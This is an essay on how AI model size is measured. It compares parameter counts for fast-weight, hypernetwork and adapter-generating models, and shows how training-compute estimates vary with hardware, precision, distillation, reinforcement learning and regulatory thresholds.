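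Training compute doesn't include the updates a model makes to its fast weights after release. When Qwen3-Next reads a text of 262,144 tokens, it makes about 300 million updates to its fast-weight matrices. This is a kind of learning, since each update is a gradient step, but the updates take only about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP in total, or roughly a ten-billionth of the training compute.

At the same rate of about seven FLOP per weight, the two-layer fast networks imagined above would use about a billion FLOP per token, nearly a fifth of what the stored parameters need. The training compute figure leaves out more of a model's learning when the design moves more of that learning to runtime.

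In today's hybrid models, the softmax layers are the larger omission. At the end of a 262,144-token text, Qwen3-Next's 12 attention layers need about 52 billion FLOP to compare one token with all the others and average the values, almost nine times the work of its active parameters. K3.1 Pro avoids most of this computation in its attention layers. Raschka explains that, for each query, a trained component picks at most 2,048 earlier positions and the layer skips the rest. With the same limit, Qwen3-Next's attention layers would need about 0.4 billion FLOP per token for this step, plus the compute for choosing the positions.

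## Hypernetworks and the question of what to count

A fast-weight layer changes its matrix a little with every token it reads. A hypernetwork outputs whole weight matrices for another network. It takes a short list of numbers, called a code, and turns it into weights:

$$W = H(e)$$

Here *e* is the code, *H* is the hypernetwork (or generator), and *W* is a matrix in the main network, which does the actual task. The code can stand for a layer, a task or an input such as a document.

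The simplest generator is linear. If the code has *m* numbers, the generator stores *m* matrices and mixes them in the proportions that the code gives:

$$W = e_1B_1 + e_2B_2 + \dots + e_mB_m$$

With two stored matrices and the code (2, −1), for example,

$$W = 2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The backward pass computes the gradient for *W* as it would in an ordinary layer, then continues into the generator to compute gradients for the stored matrices and the code. The optimizer updates those, and the generator produces the next *W* from them. So *W* has as many entries as any other weight matrix, but training changes them only through the stored matrices and the code.

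### When a generator saves parameters

Suppose the generator makes *L* matrices of size *d* by *d*, each from its own code. It learns *md*² numbers for the stored matrices and *mL* for the codes, and it generates *Ld*² weights. It therefore saves parameters only if

$$L > \frac{m}{1 - m/d^2} \approx m$$

With codes of 64 numbers and matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, the counts are:

| Matrices generated | Learned numbers | Generated weights |
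|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.11 million | 1.05 million |
| 64 | 67.11 million | 67.11 million |
| 100 | 67.12 million | 104.86 million |
| 10,000 | 67.75 million | 10.49 billion |

A generator that makes one matrix has 64 times as many learned numbers as it outputs. If it makes 100 matrices, it has 36 percent fewer learned numbers than it outputs, and each extra matrix adds only 64 more.

The generator saves parameters but limits how the layers' matrices can differ, because all are mixtures of the same 64. If all the codes were identical, every layer would have the same weights and the main network would be a looped model. If each code had as many numbers as there are layers, each layer could have its own matrix, as in an ordinary network, but the generator would save nothing. *Hypernetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), the Google paper that gave the method its current name, describes it as a relaxed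 form of weight sharing.

When the code comes from an input, *L* can grow without limit, since nobody has to store the codes. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) uses a generator to classify cases in which only some of the measurements are available. Twenty possible measurements give 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to train a separate classifier for each, but one generator supplies a classifier for any of them.

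They also cite a theorem by Galanti and Wolf that, for the same error, a generated network can be much smaller than a single network that takes the list of available measurements as an extra input. But the theorem leaves out the size of the generator, so it doesn't show that the whole system is smaller.

### Generating an image network

Ha and his colleagues first tested the idea on image recognition. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they generated one layer of 12,544 weights from a code of four numbers. The generator had 4,240 parameters, and accuracy was 99.24 percent, compared with 99.28 percent for the ordinary network.

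This generator saves parameters even though it produces only one layer, because it builds the layer in 16 slices and uses the same output matrices for all of them. The rule above still holds, since the number of pieces made from the same stored matrices must exceed *m*, and a layer can contain many pieces.

The harder test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The generator produced 36 layers of a 40-layer network, in blocks of 2,304 weights, each block from its own code of 64 numbers. The researchers tried two widths. The generated counts below follow from the design:

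| Network | Learned parameters | Generated weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 0.563 million | none | 6.73% |
| Narrow, hypernetwork | 0.097 million | 0.558 million | 8.02% |
| Wide, ordinary | 2.236 million | none | 5.66% |
| Wide, hypernetwork | 0.148 million | 2.226 million | 7.23% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the ordinary network's parameter count. With the hypernetwork, the count grows by only about half, because the generator stays at some 76,000 parameters and only the number of codes increases, from 242 to 966.

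The wide hypernetwork has a fifteenth of the ordinary network's learned parameters and an error 1.57 points higher. Even with 2.2 million generated weights, it also does worse than the narrow ordinary network, which has 0.563 million parameters and does about a quarter of the arithmetic per image. The comparison doesn't show whether the hypernetwork does better than an ordinary network with the same 0.148 million learned parameters, because the smallest ordinary network tested was nearly four times that size.

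### Weights that change at every step

The second version generates weights for a recurrent network, which reads a text one character at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. An ordinary recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, but here a smaller recurrent network reads the current character and the main network's state and outputs a new code at each step.

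Generating full matrices this way would have taken *m* times the memory of the ordinary network. Ha and colleagues found that impractical, so their main network keeps one learned matrix, and the generator outputs one number per row to scale that row. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 1,000 generated numbers change a million weights at every step.

This version has more learned parameters than the network it improves on. The researchers tested it on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. The last column is the loss in bits per character:

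| Network | Learned parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,000 units | 4.25 million | 1.312 |
| LSTM, 1,250 units | 6.57 million | 1.306 |
| LSTM with layer normalization | 4.26 million | 1.267 |
| LSTM with hypernetwork | 4.91 million | 1.265 |
| LSTM with both | 4.92 million | 1.250 |

Making the LSTM wider added 2.3 million parameters and lowered the loss by 0.006, while the hypernetwork added 0.66 million and lowered it by 0.047. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard average and spread, gave almost the same improvement as the hypernetwork by adding only about 10,000 parameters. Using the two together improved the result further. In a larger test, on English-to-French translation, the hypernetwork raised the score of Google's production-scale system from 38.95 to 40.03.

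### Generators that write adapters

Generating all the weights of a large language model would be far too expensive, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, point out. Current generators write adapters instead, usually of a kind called LoRA. An adapter leaves a trained matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + UV$$

*U* is a *d* × *r* matrix and *V* is *r* × *d*. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8, they hold 65,536 numbers together, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Developers normally train a separate adapter for each task.

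*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator, trained at Sakana AI, that produces an adapter from a sentence or two about the task. A separate text model turns the description into a code, which the generator combines with codes identifying the layer and matrix to be adapted. The main network is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Each adapter has 3.4 million numbers, and the generator has three versions, with 5, 34 and 55 million learned parameters.

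The versions differ in size mostly because of their output layers. The largest generates both thin matrices at once, and for a width of 4,096 its output layer alone has about 34 million parameters. The smallest generates one row or column at a time and reuses the same output layer for each, much as the digit network reused its slices.

Here the number of tasks takes the place of *L*. The largest generator has as many parameters as 16 adapters, so it saves storage when there are more than 16 tasks. The team trained on up to 479 tasks, which would require 1.6 billion parameters in separate adapters.

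When it had to reproduce only nine existing adapters, the generator matched them, with an average score of about 73 on nine tests. As the number of adapters grew toward 479, the reproductions fell to around 65 percent of the originals' performance. Training the generator directly on the tasks worked better than having it copy adapters. These are the average scores on ten tests that were not among the training tasks:

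| Method | Learned numbers added | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct alone | none | 55.8 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | none | 61.0 |
| Small generator | 5 million | 65.9 |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 3.4 million | 66.3 |
| Large generator | 55 million | 67.7 |

A single shared adapter provides nearly all of the gain over the bare model. The large generator adds 1.4 points with 16 times as many learned parameters, and the small one adds nothing. Adapters trained for each test do better still, averaging 75.8 against the large generator's 73.9 on the eight tests that allow the comparison. The description also has to fit the task. In the version trained on nine adapters, descriptions from other tasks cut the average from 73.3 to 51.4, below the bare model's score.

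The same group's next generator, described in *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), turns a document into an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The generator has 309 million learned parameters, and the model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, has about 2.6 billion. Gemma reads the document once, and the generator turns each layer's intermediate results into adapter weights for one matrix in that layer. Across Gemma's 26 layers, that comes to about 2.4 million weights for every 8,000 tokens of text.

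On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5 percent of the score that Gemma gets with the passage in its prompt. Writing the adapter took under a second. Fine-tuning an adapter on questions generated from the passage took over 100 seconds and gave worse answers. On a test with longer documents, the generator reached 86 percent in 0.2 seconds, while fine-tuning on the test question itself reached 90 percent in 40 seconds.

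In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It nearly always succeeded with texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context window. However, the team suspects that the generator works as if every later question will be about the document.

*SHINE*, mainly from Peking University, uses the language model itself as part of the generator and trained it on 6 billion tokens. Its "code" is at least as large as the adapter it produces, so the code doesn't compress anything. The saving comes from recomputing the code from the text when needed. Other 2026 generators, including *Parametric Skills* and *LatentSkill*, produce adapters from written instructions for AI agents. One advantage of the approach, according to *vSFT* (2026), is that people can store and edit an adapter as plain text and turn it into weights only when they need it.

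### Four ways to count

How many parameters does such a system have? At least four rules are possible:

- Learned numbers: those that training sets and the system keeps.
- Numbers used per token: the weights that one token passes through, counted again each time it passes through them.
- Numbers live at runtime: all the weights in memory while the system runs, whether training set them or a network produced them.
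- Bits: the length of the shortest description from which a computer could rebuild the trained system.

The table applies them to models already described and to the linear generator with 100 matrices. The last column allows 16 bits for each learned number, which is an upper limit:

| System | Learned | Used per token | Live at runtime | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion |
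| Ling-mini-beta (experts) | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 17.5 billion | 280 billion |
| Huginn (looped) | 3.5 billion | 50 billion | 3.5 billion | 56 billion |
| Qwen3-Next (fast weights) | 80 billion | 3 billion | 80 billion for one conversation, 99 billion for 1,000 | 1.3 trillion |
| Linear generator | 67 million | 105 million | 68 to 172 million | 1.1 billion |

The first three rules give the same count for a dense model, so nobody had to choose between them when nearly all large models were dense. For other models, the choice of rule can change which one ranks as larger. Ling-mini-beta has five times as many learned numbers as Huginn, but Huginn uses 59 times as many per token.

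The runtime count depends on the software as well as the model. A program can generate all 100 matrices and then delete the generator, which leaves 105 million numbers in memory. If it keeps the generator, memory holds 172 million. It can also generate each matrix just before its layer uses it and delete it afterward, so that memory never holds more than about 68 million. The outputs are the same in all three cases.

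A count of the weights used per token can miss generated weights altogether. Text-to-LoRA's adapter has 3.4 million weights, but a program can add *UV* to *W* once and keep only the sum, which is the same size as *W*. Mistral then uses as many weights per token as it did without an adapter.

Counting learned numbers comes closest to the usual meaning of "parameters," and this count is the hardest to change by rewriting the software, but hypernetworks still require decisions about what to include. Text-to-LoRA's 55 million parameters are useless without Mistral's 7 billion and the text model that processes the descriptions. In *Internalizer* (2026), most of the generator's parameters don't depend on the language model it is attached to, so developers can use the same generator with several models. Adding up those models' totals would then count the generator several times.

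*MoEGen* (2026) makes the parameter count of a mixture of experts ambiguous. It stores each expert as a short code, and a shared generator turns the codes that the router picks into adapters. If its generator were the linear one above, going from 100 experts to 1,000 would add 57,600 learned numbers and 944 million generated weights. A reported figure for "total parameters" could legitimately include either.

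In principle, bits are the best measure for these cases. If a developer expands the generator's 100 matrices and saves them as an ordinary model, the file holds 105 million numbers instead of 67 million. But the matrices are still mixtures of the same 64, so apart from rounding, specifying them takes no more bits than before. With Text-to-LoRA, anyone who has the generator can specify an adapter by its text description. A 300-character description takes about 2,400 bits, while the adapter's 3.4 million numbers take 54 million bits.

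*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) found a related pattern in adapters made from documents. Fine-tuned adapters for different documents had almost nothing in common, whereas generated ones resembled each other and concentrated their changes in fewer directions. This suggests that a number in a generated adapter carries less information than one in a fine-tuned adapter, though the study didn't measure information directly.

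Counting bits is difficult because no general method can find a model's shortest description. The rule must also limit computing time, because otherwise the code, seed and training text of a training run would count as a description of the model it produces.

Some of the bits in a model file also make no difference to what the model does. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) explains that many settings of the weights encode the same function. For instance, the hidden units in a feed-forward layer can go in any order. One layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 of these units, and specifying their order takes about 695,000 bits. The layer's feed-forward weights take up 19 billion bits, so ignoring the order would shorten the description by only 0.004 percent. There is a larger gap between the 16 bits used to store each parameter and the 2 to 3.6 bits of memorized information that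 experiments have found per parameter.

### One parameter for any dataset

The first three rules share a weakness: they count numbers without asking how precise each number is. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how much this matters with a formula that can fit any dataset with a single parameter, α:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

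*x* is the position of a data point (0, 1, 2 and so on), and τ is the number of bits of accuracy wanted for each point.

The trick is easier to see in a simpler version that Boué builds first. Take the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, and write each with two binary digits: 11, 01 and 10. Joined together, they make the binary fraction 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. This one number is the parameter. To get the values back:

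1. The first two binary digits are 11, which is 0.75.
2. Multiplying by 4 moves everything two places to the left and gives 3.375. Without the whole-number part, this is 0.375, or 0.0110 in binary. It starts with 01, which is 0.25.
3. Multiplying the original number by 16 gives 13.5. Without the whole-number part, this is 0.5, the last value.

The sine formula does the same thing after a change of variable. The sine repeats, which drops the whole-number part, and the resulting function is smooth. Boué used it to draw animals, make small color images and play a recording of a voice saying "Hello world," with a different α each time.

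The formula stores the data in the digits of α, so a thousand points at 8 bits each need 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. *spfit*, a program that applies the formula, fits a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide "perfectly with one parameter," but that parameter has nearly 1,700 digits. The formula also learns nothing from the data, so its output beyond the last stored point is unrelated to it.

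The same method would turn GPT-3 into a one-parameter model. Its 175 billion weights at 16 bits each make a string of 2.8 trillion bits, which is one number with about 840 billion decimal digits. A short program could split that number back into the weights and run the model. Nobody would build a model this way, but developers often store weights at 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the number of bits and leaves the parameter count unchanged. So a parameter count means little without the precision of each parameter, and multiplying the two gives an upper limit on how much information the model can store.

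Boué takes the formula as a reason to doubt parameter counting and to prefer minimum description length. This method adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe what the model fails to predict, and favors the model with the smallest total. Having only one parameter gives the formula no advantage under this method, because α takes as many bits to write down as the data.

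Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens take up 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Its predicted loss is 1.974 nats per token, or 2.85 bits, so a program that encodes the tokens using Chinchilla's predictions would need about 4 trillion bits. The model's 70 billion weights add 1.1 trillion, for a total of 5.1 trillion bits, less than a quarter of the original size.

### Whether compute avoids the problem

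Training compute doesn't depend on what counts as a parameter, so people who disagree about a hypernetwork's parameter count can still agree on how much compute its training took. A multiplication takes one FLOP whether the weight in it was learned, generated or just written, and the total includes the operations that generate weights.

But it is then no longer possible to work back from compute to a size. For a dense model, *C*/(6*D*) gives the number of parameters. In the linear generator, using the weights takes 6 FLOP per generated weight for each token, as usual. Making a weight takes *m* multiplications and *m* additions, or 2*m* FLOP, and the backward pass through the generator takes another 4*m*, so each set of weights costs 6*m* FLOP per generated weight. If *b* tokens share a set before the generator makes a new one, then

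$$\frac{C}{6D} = Ld^2\left(1+\frac{m}{b}\right)$$

For the generator with 67 million learned numbers and 105 million generated weights, leaving out the cost of computing the codes, this gives:

| Tokens that share a set of weights | *C*/(6*D*) |
|---|---|
| 3.2 million (one GPT-3 batch) | 105 million |
| 1,000 (one text) | 112 million |
| 64 | 210 million |
| 1 | 6.8 billion |

None of these is the number of learned parameters, and only the first is close to the number of generated ones. Text-to-LoRA freezes Mistral's own weights during training, so each takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6. Without the generator's smaller share of the compute, *C*/(6*D*) is about 4.7 billion, which is not the size of the generator, the adapter or Mistral.

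Compute also predicts a hypernetwork's performance poorly if the prediction is based on ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 test, the ordinary and generated versions of the wide network do nearly the same arithmetic on each image, and generating the weights adds little because every image in a batch shares them. Yet the ordinary version had an error of 5.66 percent and the generated version 7.23 percent. Compute does not reflect the requirement that the generated version's layers be much more alike.

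After training, generating the weights can take a very small share of the total compute. The linear generator uses 13.4 billion FLOP to make its 100 matrices, and the main network uses 0.21 billion to process one token with them. If a program saves the matrices and uses them to process a million tokens, generating them accounts for less than 0.01% of the total.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a generator that turns a document into an adapter, which lets the model answer from a prompt that no longer contains the document. With Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma needs about 42 trillion FLOP to read 8,000 tokens of a document the first time. A later question and answer totaling 100 tokens takes about half a trillion FLOP. The adapter adds 0.1% to that, or nothing once it is merged into Gemma's weights. The answer would take the same compute if the adapter's 2.4 million numbers had come from fine-tuning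 or were random.

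## How training compute is measured and where it misleads

Developers rarely keep a running count of the operations in a training run. They estimate the total afterward, and so do outside researchers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One uses the model's design and the amount of training data, which for a dense model comes down to 6*ND*. The other uses the hardware:

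$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

### Two estimates for one model

Apertus 70B is a good test case because its Swiss developers published figures for both methods. It is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 6*ND* gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give 6.74 × 10²⁴ in *Apertus*. The difference roughly matches the expected compute for comparing tokens in attention, which 6*ND* leaves out. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of 4,096 tokens, that comparison takes about 32 billion FLOP per token, or 0.48 × 10²⁴ over the whole run.

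The main run took around 6 million processor-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. Their nominal peak is 989 trillion operations per second, the figure that Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, use for the next version of the model. At full speed, 6 million hours would come to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization for large runs:

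| Method | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6*ND* | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Developers' own count | 6.74 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 million chip-hours at 30% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 million chip-hours at 40% | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 million chip-hours at 50% | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips at 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁵ |

The last row uses another published figure, from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who say such a run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions and other overhead. An outsider who knew only that figure would count some idle time as training and estimate nearly twice the actual compute. The European Union's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within the range of these estimates.

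The developers measured a speed of 723 tokens per second per chip at full scale, which works out to 33 percent utilization. But this calculation needs the number of operations per token, which comes from the first method, counting operations. A hardware estimate that uses a developer's own utilization figure is therefore not an independent check on that count. Epoch prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information about the model.

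The gap can be larger for a mixture of experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6*N*ₐ*D* gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Using a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second per chip and a guess of 40 percent utilization, the hardware method gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much and just above the European threshold.

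Reflection's own utilization figures of 18 to 21 percent lower the hardware estimate to between 4.7 and 5.5 × 10²⁴. That is still well above the formula's result, possibly because of how Reflection counts attention. If every layer compared each token with a whole text of 16,384 tokens, the operation count would rise to 4.8 × 10²⁴. But five in every six of Beam's attention layers compare each token with only the previous 512, so most of those extra operations would not have taken place.

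Utilization varies too much between runs to guess safely. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent when training its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 chips. Xu and colleagues report 20 to 33 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5. They note that their chips run under a power limit and can't reach the nominal peak.

### FLOP at 16, 8 and 4 bits

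Both methods usually count all FLOP equally, although a 4-bit multiplication uses far fewer computing resources than a 16-bit one and is less exact. Epoch doesn't adjust its figures for this. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports the speed of 4-bit training as the equivalent 16-bit work divided by the chip's 16-bit peak. The result measures how fast training progresses, but not how fully the 4-bit circuits are used.

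The number format affects compute estimates based on hardware because chips typically do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. Choosing the wrong peak speed can distort an estimate more than a poor guess at utilization. Epoch mentions MedBERT, which trained for a week on a single processor. Its developers didn't say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, and these omissions alone make the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

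Low precision also affects how much a model learns from each operation. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe the effect as a reduction in the effective parameter count. *QuEST* (2025) puts the same idea into the Chinchilla law, with a multiplier that depends on the training precision *P*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\big(N \cdot \mathrm{eff}(P)\big)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

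Suppose a low-precision format had a multiplier of 0.7. A model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, would perform like one with 49 billion, and its predicted loss would rise by 0.011. A run with a multiplier of 1 could reach the same loss with about 30 percent less compute, but 6*ND* gives the same total in either format for a given model size and number of training tokens.

Researchers have not agreed on a multiplier for discounting low-precision training compute, because it depends on the training method. *QuEST* reports stable training even with 1-bit weights and activations, and finds 4 bits slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher precision. Its method moved the best trade-off to a lower precision than Kumar and colleagues had found, so a fixed discount for 4-bit training based on their work would already be out of date.

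Kumar and colleagues also found that more training compute can make a model worse if its weights are rounded to fewer bits after training, as developers often do to make models cheaper to run. The damage from rounding grows with the amount of training data and eventually outweighs the benefit of further training. Small models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter are particularly at risk.

### Better recipes

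A developer can lower the loss at a fixed number of FLOP by improving the architecture, the optimizer or the data. Reflection measures each improvement as a gain in compute efficiency. It first trains several sizes of model with its existing recipe and fits a curve, $L = aC^{b} + c$, to their losses. If a new recipe reaches loss *L* with compute *C*, its efficiency is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

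A new training recipe's compute multiplier is the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new one used. The multiplier is sensitive to small changes in loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by 0.01 at Chinchilla's budget takes about 45 percent more compute.

Reflection treats efficiency changes of under 5 percent as noise and accepts a new recipe only if the gain appears at several model sizes. The developers of Apertus report that their architecture and optimizer improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent in tests on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The final model has 70 billion, and the gain could differ at that size. Such results are hard to turn into a general rate of progress because gains can change with scale. For example, the sevenfold gain that Ant Group measured for its mixture of experts depended on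 the compute budget.

Data affects efficiency too. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens include only 13.7 trillion different ones, because Reflection repeated its code and scientific text more than twice on average. A repeated token takes as many FLOP as a new one, but the model may learn less from it. Reflection repeated data to the same extent in its smaller tests so recipes that depended on new text would not look better than they were.

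Because training recipes differ, a model from 2026 can outperform one from 2023 that took more compute to train. Compute is still a good guide to performance when the recipe stays the same. Reflection trained models with 300 million to 23.4 billion active parameters, and their loss followed the predicted curve over four orders of magnitude of compute.

### Compute spent on another model

Developers often train a small model to imitate the output of a larger one, which is called distillation, or have the larger model write training text for it. The small model then benefits from compute that its own training compute figure may not include.

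Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. There are at least three possible figures for the small model's compute:

| What the figure includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Also the writing of the text | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the training of the large model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

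The largest of the three amounts is about 400 times the smallest, and only it exceeds the European threshold for systemic risk. Including everything is not clearly right either, because the large model may have generated text for dozens of other models, and its full training compute would then be added to each one's total. Reporting the three amounts separately would avoid this problem.

Epoch's database counts the compute used to train any existing model that a developer builds on as part of the new model's total. For example, Apertus 1.5 was made by training the finished Apertus 70B on about 2 trillion more tokens. The extra training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but the total including the original model is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025, Epoch asked whether the total should also include the compute used to generate training text with another model, but left the question open.

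### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Each attempt may require the model to generate thousands of tokens, and chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on existing text.

Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. That was more than twice as many chip-days as it had used for pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated attempts.

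If Reflection trained once on every token that Beam generated, the roughly 80 percent of chips that generated text did only a quarter of the arithmetic, or 2 of the 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Each of these chips would have done less than a tenth as much arithmetic per second as a training chip, because a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

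This stage therefore made up the larger part of Beam's training compute when estimated from chip time, but probably the smaller part when estimated by counting operations. Reflection reports over 100 million attempts. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, those attempts would need to average nearly 180,000 tokens each to match the pretraining compute. This estimate leaves out attention, which can add considerable compute in long texts.

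Many published compute totals cover only pretraining, and Epoch records compute for fine-tuning in a separate column. Leaving out the later stages made little difference when they were tiny. But Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as reinforcement learning compute increased, with no sign of leveling off. For a model like Beam, a reader needs to know which stages the figure includes.

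A model can also do better, with the same weights and training compute, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Apertus 1.5 has a thinking mode that users can turn on for a single request. Xu and colleagues report that it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by up to 20 percentage points.

Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take that model about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, compared with about 9 × 10²³ for its pretraining. But each question requires new reasoning, and the model had to learn during training how to use it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that runtime compute can replace some training compute, but at a rate that differs between tasks. A regulator therefore can't use a single conversion rate to add the two together.

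### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, illustrates several of these problems. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Transformer*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

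Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reasoning techniques that made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training. Epoch estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

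Epoch illustrates the effect on total cost with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining raises the total from $202 million to $602 million. Tripling the post-training raises it to $206 million, a 2 percent increase, for at least the same benefit. Epoch also estimates that the new techniques could match the original model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for a total of $22 million. It bases the tenfold saving on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

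OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because the larger model would have needed more experiments, high-quality training tasks and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Pretraining compute still predicted the results of more pretraining when GPT-4.5 came out. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well on benchmarks as the trend predicted. However, pretraining compute could not predict how GPT-4.5 would compare with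 a model with better post-training.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold each year, a rate that would give a 56-fold increase over that period. Some of those largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their best competitors.

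The comparison covers only the final training runs, so it doesn't show that compute no longer matters. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. The usual definition of *C* leaves out these experiments, even though developers use them to find more efficient training methods.

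Second, post-training cannot stay a small share of training compute indefinitely. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further tripling would be a major expense. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

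OpenAI did not publish the compute for either model, so the comparison is an estimate. Epoch is less certain of the exact amounts than of which model used more.

### Why laws use compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute over parameter count. The European Union's two thresholds are 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The later AI Diffusion Framework and state laws on the most advanced models use the same figure.

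The main reason for using training compute as a regulatory threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, is "the ease with which it can, albeit imperfectly, pre-identify potentially dangerous systems". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is a measurable input that every leading model needs, so regulators can step in early. Tests of a model's abilities would measure risk more directly, but developers can run them only once a model exists.

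Developers can apply such a threshold fairly easily. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained for about €500,000. Its developers measured the average speed of their chips in each stage of training, multiplied it by the time taken and got a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, so no reasonable error could change the result. For models closer to the threshold, such as Apertus and Beam, the choice of method could affect the result.

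In 2024, AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the focus on FLOP misplaced and the US threshold arbitrary, and observes that models already capable of assisting harmful activities fell below it. It also argues that more efficient training methods will weaken the link between compute and ability.

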